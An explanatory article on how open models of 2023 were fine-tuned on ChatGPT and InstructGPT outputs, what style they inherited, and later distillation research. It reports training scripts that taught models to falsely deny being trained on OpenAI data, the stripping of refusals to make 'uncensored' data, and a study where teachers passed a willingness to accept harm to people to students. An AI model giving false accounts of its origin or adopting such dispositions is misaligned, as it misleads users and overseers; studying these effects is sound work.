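# How training on ChatGPT's outputs spread its style to other language models

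## How ChatGPT's answers became training data for open models

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational AI system, in November 2022. Within a few months, university groups and independent developers were training their own language models on answers that ChatGPT or an older OpenAI model had written. This cost a few hundred dollars and needed almost no human writing. Along with ChatGPT's usefulness, the resulting models picked up much of its style, including its stock phrases and numbered lists. Some even identified themselves as ChatGPT when users asked who they were.

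### Base models, teachers and students

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large corpus, and a model with only this training is called a base model. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or just as easily with more questions, since lists of questions also occur in the corpus. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found that OpenAI's base GPT-3 could hardly follow instructions and usually generated irrelevant or repetitive text, running on without stopping.

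Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to turn a base model into an assistant. The developer collects prompts paired with example answers and trains the model further, so that it gives a higher probability to each successive token of those answers. The whole process of turning a base model into an assistant is called post-training. It can also include preference training, which favours answers that people or a judging model preferred, and other reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's 2023 article *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models*, the open models available then had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. How they answered therefore depended heavily on who wrote the examples.

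When another model writes the examples, researchers call that model the teacher, the model in training the student, and the procedure distillation. The term is older than chatbots. In the classic version, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Let p(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v at some position in an answer, and q(v) the student's. Classic distillation minimises

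−Σ p(v) log q(v),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose the teacher has written "As an AI" and gives 90% to "language", 6% to "assistant" and the rest to other words. The student gets all of those numbers, including the ones for words that the teacher did not end up using.

With text alone, the student gets only the token that the teacher wrote. The quantity to minimise becomes −log q(y), where y is that token. If the teacher answered the same prompt many times, sampling from its unaltered probabilities, the average of this quantity would equal the classic one, because each token would turn up as often as p says. But the datasets of 2023 mostly held one answer per prompt. The student therefore learned from a small sample of the teacher's possible answers, and such a sample captures frequent patterns much better than rare ones. A phrase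 that opens one answer in ten will occur thousands of times in 70,000 conversations, while a particular fact may occur once or never.

Outsiders who wanted to train a model on ChatGPT had to use the text it produced. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that users of a commercial model can send it any input through its programming interface (API), but cannot see its training data, architecture or next-token probabilities. They called training on the model's outputs "model imitation". Text has one practical advantage over probabilities, which is that the teacher and student models need not share a vocabulary of tokens, so anyone could pair any teacher with any base model.

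### From Self-Instruct to UltraChat

The method began with *Self-Instruct* in December 2022, in which base GPT-3 wrote its own training data instead of learning from a stronger model. Wang and colleagues started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3 in earlier rounds, and had it write new ones. They then prompted it for matching inputs and answers. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of shared word sequences, was below 0.7 against every existing instruction, which kept the tasks from becoming variations on a few themes.

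One of the researchers checked 200 examples by hand and judged the output correct and acceptable in only 58% of them. Training GPT-3 on these examples still raised its score on a benchmark of 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. That was just below the 40.8 scored by an early version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's series of models trained to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues suggested that even the faulty examples gave useful guidance, because most were in the right format or partly correct. If so, much of what the model learned was what form an answer should take.

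In the variation that turned out to matter most, Wang and colleagues kept their instructions but had text-davinci-003, a newer and much better InstructGPT model, write new answers to all of them. GPT-3 trained on these answers did 10% better in human evaluation than GPT-3 trained on its own answers. Wang and colleagues noted that training on the stronger model's answers amounted to distillation.

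Outsiders still needed a strong base model that they could train on their own machines and proof that the method was affordable. Meta supplied the base model with LLaMA in early 2023. In March, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from a Stanford group, showed that the method was affordable. The group started from the same 175 seed tasks and had text-davinci-003 write both new instructions and the answers, which produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. That is 24 GPU-hours, compared with 82,000 to train the base model. In a blind comparison, five of the student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

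Alpaca was trained on text-davinci-003's outputs, though popular accounts often describe it as a copy of ChatGPT. The Decoder, for instance, says that GPT-3.5 generated the examples and then calls the method fine-tuning with "ChatGPT examples". The two models are easy to confuse because the name GPT-3.5 covers both text-davinci-003 and the original ChatGPT. But Taori and colleagues list them separately, and found that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, as text-davinci-003's were. Alpaca is thus good evidence that a student model picks up its teacher's style from text alone, but the style it picked up was text-davinci-003's rather than ChatGPT's.

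ChatGPT's own words entered the training data through ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. By March 2023 it held tens of thousands of them, which developers could use without inventing prompts or paying for answers. On 30 March, a team of students and faculty from Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities released Vicuna, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on about 70,000 of these conversations. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team's announcement, puts the training cost at around $300 for the 13-billion-parameter version and $140 for the 7-billion-parameter one. It also says the dataset is 40 times larger than Alpaca's. That must refer to the amount of text, since Alpaca's dataset had 52,000 examples, but the shared conversations ran over many turns and ChatGPT's answers were long.

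Two technical choices made Vicuna a close imitation of ChatGPT. LMSYS computed the training loss only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, so Vicuna learned to reproduce ChatGPT's replies, with the users' messages serving only as context. The team also converted the web pages back into Markdown, a plain-text notation that marks headings and numbered lists with a few typed characters. This made layout part of the token sequence, so Vicuna could learn a numbered list the same way it learned a word. The cleaning script also removed leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, such as the "Copy code" button label, which Vicuna would otherwise have learned too.

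LMSYS reported that Vicuna gave more detailed and better-structured answers than Alpaca. To measure quality, the team had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, score answers to 80 questions. OpenAI's models therefore both wrote Vicuna's training answers and graded its output. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's, but the announcement called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

Koala came from another Berkeley group in the same weeks. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) describes it as a LLaMA model fine-tuned on selected public dialogues, and *Benchmarking quantized LLaMa-based models on the Brazilian Secondary School Exam* (2023) reports that the training data was 117,000 interactions with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues, some of whom had helped to build Koala, count GPT4All among the broad imitations of this period.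 They explained that ShareGPT and similar sources were attractive because ChatGPT was so popular that people posted its answers all over the web. A researcher could therefore gather a large and varied dataset for free without contacting OpenAI's servers. Besides ShareGPT, they used about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, a corpus built to compare human and ChatGPT answers, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels where people talked to ChatGPT bots.

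In the next datasets, ChatGPT played both parts of each conversation, so the data no longer depended on what people chose to share. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two of them. The makers of Baize took questions from Quora and Stack Overflow and had ChatGPT continue each conversation with itself. UltraChat, from May 2023, went much further, with 1.5 million dialogues in which ChatGPT wrote both the instructions and the replies. Its makers fine-tuned a LLaMA model on these dialogues and used ChatGPT as the judge in their evaluation.

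| Project | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Size | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, December 2022 | base GPT-3, from 175 human-written tasks | base GPT-3 | 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked instances | Wang and colleagues |
| Alpaca, March 2023 | text-davinci-003, from the same 175 tasks | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 examples | Taori and colleagues |
| Vicuna, March 2023 | ChatGPT's users | ChatGPT | about 70,000 conversations | LMSYS |
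| Koala, April 2023 | ChatGPT's users | ChatGPT | 117,000 interactions | *Benchmarking quantized LLaMa-based models* |
| Baize, 2023 | ChatGPT, from questions on Quora and Stack Overflow | ChatGPT | 111,500 dialogues | *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation* |
| UltraChat, May 2023 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 1.5 million dialogues | *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation* |

The sizes are not strictly comparable, because an Alpaca example is a single question and answer while a ShareGPT conversation can run to many turns. "ShareGPT" also refers to several different datasets, because LMSYS never released the conversations behind Vicuna and others worked with their own collections. *SoFA* (2024), a paper on making models follow rules, used a version with 86,000 dialogues. Gudibande and colleagues began with about 90,000 and kept about 50,000 after removing duplicates and text in languages other than English.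 LMSYS used about 125,000 conversations for later versions of Vicuna, according to a copy of its documentation on GitLink. The *Vicuna Model Card* shows that LMSYS continued to train on ShareGPT conversations after replacing LLaMA with Llama 2 as the base model.

OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues gave this as one reason for restricting Alpaca to academic research, and Koala's model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, has a similar restriction. The terms did little to slow developers in 2023, but they later became the basis for more serious disputes.

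### What ChatGPT's answers looked like

Anyone who used ChatGPT in early 2023 will recognise the following answer, which is invented, to a question about whether tomatoes or courgettes suit a small garden better:

> Certainly! As an AI language model, I don't have personal experience with gardening, but here are some factors to consider:
>
> 1. Space: Tomatoes can grow upright on stakes, while courgettes spread out and need more room.
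> 2. Sunlight: Both plants need at least six hours of direct sun a day.
> 3. Harvest: Courgettes produce a lot of fruit quickly, while tomatoes take longer to ripen.
>
> Overall, both tomatoes and courgettes can be a great choice for a small garden. The best option depends on your space, your preferences and your goals.

In a typical answer, ChatGPT agrees to help and says it has no experience of its own. It then gives a numbered list, with a one-word label and a colon at the start of each item, and ends by summarizing the list without adding anything or choosing an option. An example in Gudibande and colleagues' paper has most of these parts. Asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, ChatGPT gave an overview paragraph, a numbered list of labelled differences and a final paragraph beginning with "Overall". The researchers' imitation model gave an answer with the same three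 parts and the same "Overall", but nearly every statement in between was wrong. From their experiments, they concluded that imitation models generally copied ChatGPT's style far better than its knowledge.

The pattern appeared in the software used to run the models as well as in their training data. FastChat, LMSYS's program for training and running chatbots, began the prompt with an example conversation for any model it had no specific template for. In a copy of the 2023 code on Hugging Face, the example answer compares renewable with non-renewable energy in a numbered list, with labels such as "Cost", "Reliability" and "Flexibility". A base model continues text in the style of what precedes it, so it would tend to produce another such list even without fine-tuning. The template for Baize explicitly described an assistant that always responds "in as much detail as possible, and in Markdown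 format".

Refusals also had a fixed form. Ecosyste.ms' *Chatbot Arena* page lists a request from a FastChat user who wanted to know how to override Vicuna's "I'm sorry, as an AI language model, I cannot". Some developers filtered refusals out of the training data. An "uncensored" variant of ShareGPT, which *SoFA* also used, was made by simple string matching, with rules such as removing every ChatGPT answer that starts with "I'm sorry". It held 53,000 dialogues, compared with 86,000 in the ordinary version.

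### Removing the teacher's name

Conversations with ChatGPT sometimes mention its name or its maker. If a user asked who had made it, ChatGPT named OpenAI, and a model trained on that answer would learn to give it too. When LMSYS released Vicuna, it acknowledged that the model might have trouble "accurately identifying itself". Developers dealt with this by removing the old name from the training data and teaching the model a new one. The FastChat code has a script for each.

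The cleaning script discards any conversation in which a message from the user or the model contains "openai" or "chatgpt", ignoring capitals. This removes programmers' questions about OpenAI's API as well as ChatGPT's statements about itself. It leaves in "As an AI language model", apologies, lists and mentions of GPT-4, unless the conversation also contains one of the two strings. A later version of the script, also on Hugging Face, blocks the same two strings and adds only an error message, "Too many requests in 1 hour", which had appeared in the data as if it were one of ChatGPT's answers.

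The second script, which the FastChat developers adapted from Koala's, generates fixed dialogues about identity. It holds three groups of questions and pairs every question in a group with every answer:

- Nine ways of asking for the model's name, with five answers that introduce it as Vicuna.
- Seven ways of asking who made it, with seven answers that credit LMSYS.
- Sixty-eight questions such as "Are you ChatGPT?" or "Are you based on GPT-4?", with twelve answers that all begin with "No".

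That makes 910 dialogues, of which 816 are denials. Some of the denials are false. Six of the questions ask, in various ways, whether the model was trained or fine-tuned on OpenAI data, and the script answers "No" to all of them, although the model's fine-tuning data consisted of ChatGPT's answers. Presumably nobody meant to deceive, since the script treats all questions that name a company alike and gives the same denial about data from Google and IBM. Still, these dialogues train a model to give a false account of its origin, so its answers about its teacher are not reliable evidence of what the rest of its data contains.

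In a later sample training file on Hugging Face, small talk surrounds the model's name, so "I am Vicuna" also appears in the middle of a conversation, after a greeting or before a goodbye. Another dataset on Hugging Face contains identity questions in three languages, many of them about OpenAI, including one about whether its chief executive, Sam Altman, helped create the model. Other projects left the name out of the training data and put it in the system prompt, the hidden text that precedes a conversation, where it works only while the prompt is present. FastChat's templates for Baize and for StableLM, a model from the company Stability AI, both introduce the assistant by name and developer.

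None of these measures affected the style. A builder could delete two words with a few lines of code, but no similar list of strings could remove the habit of answering in labelled points. Few builders in 2023 would have wanted to remove it, since they were after detailed, well-structured answers. Self-identification, meaning what a model answers when asked which model it is, could therefore fail to match its writing style from the beginning. A model that calls itself Vicuna may write like ChatGPT, while another may pick up ChatGPT's name from a handful of stray sentences without having learned much else from it.

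### Answers written by people

The alternative was to have people write the answers, as OpenAI had done. According to The Decoder's summary of an argument by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, the company had large human-written datasets for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The largest open effort was OpenAssistant, in which volunteers wrote both prompts and replies. It collected 66,497 conversation trees, each consisting of a prompt with several alternative continuations. Databricks had its own employees write the examples for its model Dolly.

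Schulman argued for human data on grounds of accuracy. Training a model to state a fact does no harm if the base model already contains that fact. If it doesn't, the model learns to produce an answer whether or not it has the information. Nobody can say exactly which facts LLaMA contains, and a larger teacher model with wider knowledge will supply thousands of answers that go beyond them. But this argument applies to any writer who knows more than the student model, including human volunteers, so it does not favour OpenAssistant as clearly as it might seem to. Schulman's own remedy was reinforcement learning.

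The Decoder also warned that a model trained on ChatGPT's outputs will mostly produce similar text and reproduce ChatGPT's biases and weaknesses. As such text spreads online and later models train on it, OpenAI's models and open models could amplify each other's errors.

Human writing, however, cost more than model output and was harder to collect at scale. Wang and colleagues had already written that human-written instruction data is expensive and tends towards tasks researchers find familiar. UltraChat had more than twenty times as many dialogues as OpenAssistant had conversation trees, and it was finished within half a year of ChatGPT's release.

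### Four questions

The history above raises at least four separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. People often combine them into the single claim that open models copied ChatGPT and so all AI now sounds the same.

1. Does a student copy its teacher's style? Alpaca's short answers and Vicuna's long ones suggest that it does. To show it properly takes controlled experiments, in which the base model stays the same and only the teacher's text varies.
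2. Does the copy last? Developers have since replaced every model in the table, and their successors went through more data, several teachers and further stages of post-training. What may remain is a teacher signature, statistical habits of the teacher's text that one can still measure in the student's.
3. Do current models share one style? They might do so without having copied each other, for instance because raters everywhere prefer the same kind of answer. A register is a variety of language that belongs to a situation, like legal prose, and many writers can share one while remaining distinguishable.
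4. Would a predictor treat them as one author? A predictor here is a language model considered only as a system that works out how a text continues, which includes working out who probably wrote it. It might put all AI assistants into a single author type, a group of writers that it treats alike, or it might keep ChatGPT, Claude and the others apart. This depends on which distinctions help it to predict the next token, and two styles that look identical to a human reader may still differ enough to be worth telling apart.

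## Fine-tuning experiments: what a student model copies from its teacher

When a developer fine-tunes a student on a teacher's text, the training minimises the single-token loss −log q(y), added up over the whole dataset. Write x for a prompt, y for the teacher's answer and yₜ for the token at position t of that answer. With θ standing for the student's parameters, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ),

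where the inner sum runs over the tokens of one answer and the outer sum over all the answers in the dataset. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) gives the same loss, averaged over the answers, as the usual objective for distillation from text alone.

### Why a student picks up style before facts

Each token adds one equally weighted term to the loss, whether it is a comma, the word "Overall" or the year of a battle. The terms differ in how often they push the student in the same direction. For each token, training raises the student's score for that token in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the student already gives it, and lowers the scores of the alternatives.

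Suppose a teacher opens half of its final paragraphs with "Overall", while the student, before fine-tuning, gives that word a probability of 2% there. In a set of 50,000 answers, 25,000 will push the probability up. These answers cover subjects as different as cooking, tax and Python, and have little in common except that each is about to end when the word appears. The student can therefore lower its loss most easily by learning a general rule about how answers end, which it will then apply to prompts it has never seen. The other 25,000 answers push the probability down, and the two effects balance once it reaches the teacher's 50%, which can happen long before the data runs out.

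A fact that occurs in only one answer, such as the town where a minor composer died, is reinforced by only that example. The form of such statements recurs across many answers, with the name of a place following "died in". A student can lower its loss by learning to put a plausible town there, whether or not it knows the right one. This is the mechanism behind Schulman's warning about unfamiliar facts.

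The student also has an advantage because its base model has already seen a lot of well-organised explanatory prose. *LIMA* (2023), a paper on training assistants with very little data, called this idea the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. Its training set had only 1,000 examples, with varied prompts but answers in one consistent style, so style was the only training signal common to all of them.

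In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how little tuning changes a base model's choice of tokens. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the text so far and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. Meta's Llama 2 and its chat version had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions. In three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, one of them Llama 2 and Vicuna, only 5–7% of the chosen tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", the "1" that opens a numbered list, and the first piece of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder.

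Those percentages understate the change because the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had started. At 6%, a 300-token answer has 18 places where the base model would probably have chosen a different token, and many of them come early enough to affect the rest of the answer. Still, Lin and colleagues also got assistant-style answers from base models without fine-tuning them. They put three example answers in the prompt, each of which affirmed the question, listed points in detail and closed with a summary. The results could match those of a fine-tuned model, Mistral-7b-Instruct, so it is unsurprising that training on tens of thousands of examples can also produce this style.

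In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 8,000 factual questions that the models could already answer and 8,000 that they could not. In the first one or two passes through the data, the models learned the question-and-answer format, and their accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set peaked at 93%. As they then began to absorb the new facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. There was no such fall when the researchers left out the unfamiliar questions. When they updated only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, the model learned the format but only 1% of the new facts.

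The same thing happened, more mildly, with real imitation data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 15,000 of the Alpaca examples. A judging model chose its answers 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8% before training. Its accuracy on facts outside the training data ended 2.6 points below where it started and 7.4 points below its peak during training.

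### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande and colleagues ran the most thorough early test of what a student model copies from ChatGPT. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on ShareGPT-Mix, their collection of publicly shared ChatGPT answers, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. They trained each student for one pass through its data and computed the loss only on ChatGPT's side of the conversations.

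To measure style, the researchers compared each student's answer with a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. Because ChatGPT's own answers vary, they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first, as a rough ceiling. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the share of the gap between LLaMA and this ceiling that training closed. For lists, that is (81 − 13) / (83 − 13), or 97%.

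| Agreement with a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
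| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

With 20 million tokens, the student closed 70% of the gap in word overlap, and more than seven times as much data added only 7 points. The list measure rose more slowly, reaching 53% after 20 million tokens. It counts only prompts where ChatGPT gave a list, so a student that answered everything with a list would score 100%. The correlation in length is better evidence that the students learned when to write in a certain way, because a student that always wrote at one length could not have matched both ChatGPT's long and short answers.

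But the training lowered the models' scores on Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions. LLaMA 13B fell from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31, so the gap grew from 11 points to 16, which is −45% on the scale of the table's last column. The 7B model fell from 17 to 10. ShareGPT-Mix also did not improve results on tests of general academic knowledge and programming, however much of it the researchers used.

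The students' scores on Natural Questions may have fallen partly because of how they phrased their answers, so the drop does not show that they forgot a quarter of what they knew. The benchmark counts an answer only if it matches the expected one exactly, and these students had just been trained to write paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks. They report using three worked examples in the test prompt in one part of their paper and none in another. Without examples, the students would have had no indication that the test expected only a name. Forgetting of the kind that Kaplan and colleagues observed may also have contributed, but they saw it mainly after repeated passes through the data.

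A related experiment supports the explanation from format. Gudibande and colleagues showed ChatGPT sample questions from the benchmark and had it write 6,000 similar ones with brief answers. LLaMA 13B trained on these scored 27, which closed 64% of the gap, and the 7B model scored 22. The 6,000 questions can have covered only a small part of the material on the test, so the students must have drawn mostly on facts that LLaMA already held. The training taught them to state those facts in the required form. Gudibande and colleagues similarly described fine-tuning in general as a lightweight way to get a model to extract its own knowledge.

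The students did much better in human ratings than on the benchmarks. About 70 crowd workers compared their answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which, and judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good or better. More imitation data hardly changed these ratings, but a larger base model raised them. Ratings by GPT-4 showed the same trends. According to Gudibande and colleagues, workers without expert knowledge or much time judged answers by their confident tone and tidy structure. This casts doubt on the 92% that Vicuna had scored against ChatGPT with GPT-4 as the judge.

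The students also picked up ChatGPT's caution. Gudibande and colleagues had them continue text fragments from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings that can lead a model to produce offensive language. The more imitation data a student had seen, the less toxic its continuations were, because it had learned to decline in the way ChatGPT did. The students thus gained, at little cost, useful behaviour that OpenAI had paid to develop. The paper's later conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, emphasises this finding more and concludes that imitation can help a model follow instructions and avoid toxic output but cannot close the gap in capability.

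### Changing the teacher and changing the student

Gudibande and colleagues used only one teacher, ChatGPT, in their comparisons of student models. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues varied the teacher and the base model separately. They trained a classifier, a separate neural network, to tell which of two models had written a given answer, and used its accuracy as their measure.

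One experiment fine-tuned two base models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, on the ChatGPT dialogues of UltraChat. The classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two models dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The other experiment kept the base model fixed. The assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered the same UltraChat prompts, and a separate copy of the base model Qwen2.5 7B was then trained on each set of answers. The classifier could tell the two students apart 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for their teachers.

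| | Base models | Teachers | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same teacher | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B | ChatGPT | 59.8% |
| Different teachers | Qwen2.5 7B for both | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B | 98.9% |

Accuracy understates the contrast between students of the same teacher and students of different teachers. If a classifier distinguishes two equally common sources with accuracy a, the total variation distance between their texts is at least 2a − 1. This distance ranges from 0, when the two sources have identical distributions of text, to 1, when no text could come from both. The lower bound is about 0.20 for the two students of ChatGPT and 0.98 for the students of different teachers.

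Together, these results are the clearest evidence that the teacher's text influences how a freshly fine-tuned student writes far more than the base model does. The base model still has some influence, or the 59.8% figure would have been closer to 50%. The experiments also test only the simplest case, in which a base model with no earlier assistant training learns from a single teacher and receives no further training. Commercial developers rarely train models this way now.

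### Weak students and small datasets

One objection to the finding that imitation passes on style and little else is that the student models of 2023 were weak and their datasets small. Gudibande and colleagues partly agreed. They noted that they had used perhaps a thousandth as much text as pretraining does, and that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous dataset or a better base model. In their experiments, using a larger base model raised benchmark scores, but adding more imitation data did not.

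Later work shows that a student's strength does affect what it can use. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave student models the first 25%, 50% or 75% of 1,000 correct solutions and checked whether they could finish them. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71.0% of the time, and one with 4 billion succeeded 91.9% of the time. Nearly all the difference came from solutions that the smallest model found hard to continue, where success rose from 48.0% to 84.8%. A correct solution may therefore be poor training data for a student that cannot follow it. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that mathematics solutions polished by a stronger model got higher quality scores but could be worse training data for a small model than its own solutions, because their style was harder for it to learn.

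Even so, distillation usually helps. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that students performed better after distillation than before it in most of the combinations tested, and that a large gap between teacher and student hurt performance only on some tasks.

The amount of data turned out to matter less than the objection assumes. The strongest evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The fine-tuned model scored 56.7% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, up from 16.7% before. ShareGPT-Mix contained several times as many examples, though chat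 answers are much shorter than reasoning examples, and it improved no benchmark. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues) reports a notable gain from fewer than 920 examples.

So a student can now copy more than presentation. This student was larger and already well trained in mathematics, and the text it learned from showed how to work on a problem as well as how to present the answer.

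### What a student learns from a reasoning teacher

To see which part of the reasoning text affected the student's performance, Li, Cao and colleagues damaged the text in various ways. They started from 4,618 correct solutions by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, trained a new student on each damaged version, and averaged each student's scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training text | Average score |
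|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| 67% of reasoning steps deleted | 53.5 |
| Unrelated order imposed by inserting steps throughout | 44.5 |

The last row refers to solutions with extra steps inserted, which made the argument incoherent. Wrong answers and garbled arithmetic lowered scores only slightly, but replacing every digit cut the average to 2.7. Breaking the order of the steps eliminated the entire gain from training. The student trained on solutions with 67% of the steps missing copied the style of careful reasoning without the benefit. It used words like "wait" 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, yet scored lower than it had without training.

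In *Style over Substance* (2025), Lippmann and Yang constructed artificial reasoning texts that reproduced only the stylistic patterns of successful ones. Student models learned about as well from these as from real ones, and their performance improved even when the artificial texts led to wrong answers. The paper counts structural patterns as style along with vocabulary, so its result largely agrees with the previous one, despite seeming to contradict it. In both, the order of reasoning steps matters much more than the truth of each statement.

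This follows from the loss. The student learns to check intermediate results, a habit that recurs across thousands of solutions, in the same way it learns to write "Overall", which recurs across thousands of chat answers. A student easily copies whatever recurs in the teacher's text, and some of it is useful, as checking happens to make answers more accurate. The dispute over style and capability is therefore partly about how those terms are used.

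A separate question is whether such habits let a student solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) distinguished accuracy, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from capability, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, capability is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At k = 256, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once, so capability covers nearly every problem the model can solve at all.

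Kim and colleagues trained a small Qwen mathematics model on QwQ-32B's solutions, using only problems that the small model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 60% to 68%, but its capability did not improve, since the untrained model caught up when given enough attempts. DeepSeek's student, trained from the same base model on 800,000 answers from R1, did become more capable. The share of 2025 AIME problems it could solve within 256 attempts rose from 56.7% to 70.0%. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to new knowledge in DeepSeek's data. That is plausible, but DeepSeek also used a different teacher and at least 26 times as many answers, so the comparison cannot isolate knowledge as the cause.

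Facts remain hard for a student to learn even when it trains on the teacher's full probabilities. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) used these probabilities in a late phase of pretraining, which improved the student's reasoning but slowed its learning of facts compared with ordinary next-token training. The teacher's predictions were confident for the next step of a calculation but much less so for rare facts, which were the ones the student still lacked. On the facts where the teacher's predictions were least certain, using its probabilities halved the training signal towards the right answer.

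Students can also copy a habit that made sense only in the teacher's situation. In one method, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) describes a version where the teacher's prompt includes extra information about the problem that the student doesn't get. After training, students wrote phrases such as "the given solution", although they saw only the question. They scored between 56% and 63% on the 2025 AIME problems, down from 66% before training.

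Students can also fail to learn how much effort a problem deserves. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the effort models spend on problems with how difficult people find them. The abstract reports a correlation of 0.64 for the teachers and concludes that their students "only mimic length". The students matched human difficulty less well than their own base models, which averaged 0.534. *ReJump* (2025) found that students explored and verified more than their base models, as their teachers did, but also overthought more. These habits can help on a puzzle that rewards trying many options and hurt on ordinary mathematics problems.

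### Attitudes that the text does not show

The student models in Gudibande and colleagues' study inherited refusals that were plainly visible in the training data. When the teacher is a reasoning model, the effect on safety is less uniform. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models produced toxic text in response to harmless prompts slightly more often than ordinary instruction-tuned models (20.28% against 17.72%) and agreed with stereotypes about twice as often (10.50% against 4.91%). But they protected private information much better, leaking it in 49.70% of cases in one adversarial test, against 96.53% for the instruction-tuned models.

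Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, asked whether a teacher model can pass on an attitude to harm through text unrelated to harm. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to accept a risk to people to meet an operational goal, and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and technology questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They then trained three smaller models from other families or generations on these answers and tested them in scenarios where a business objective conflicted with someone's safety.

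The students' choices moved towards those of their teachers. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful option in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the other teacher. For IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. The effect was weaker and less regular when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a Mistral teacher. It also did not extend consistently to refusing harmful requests.

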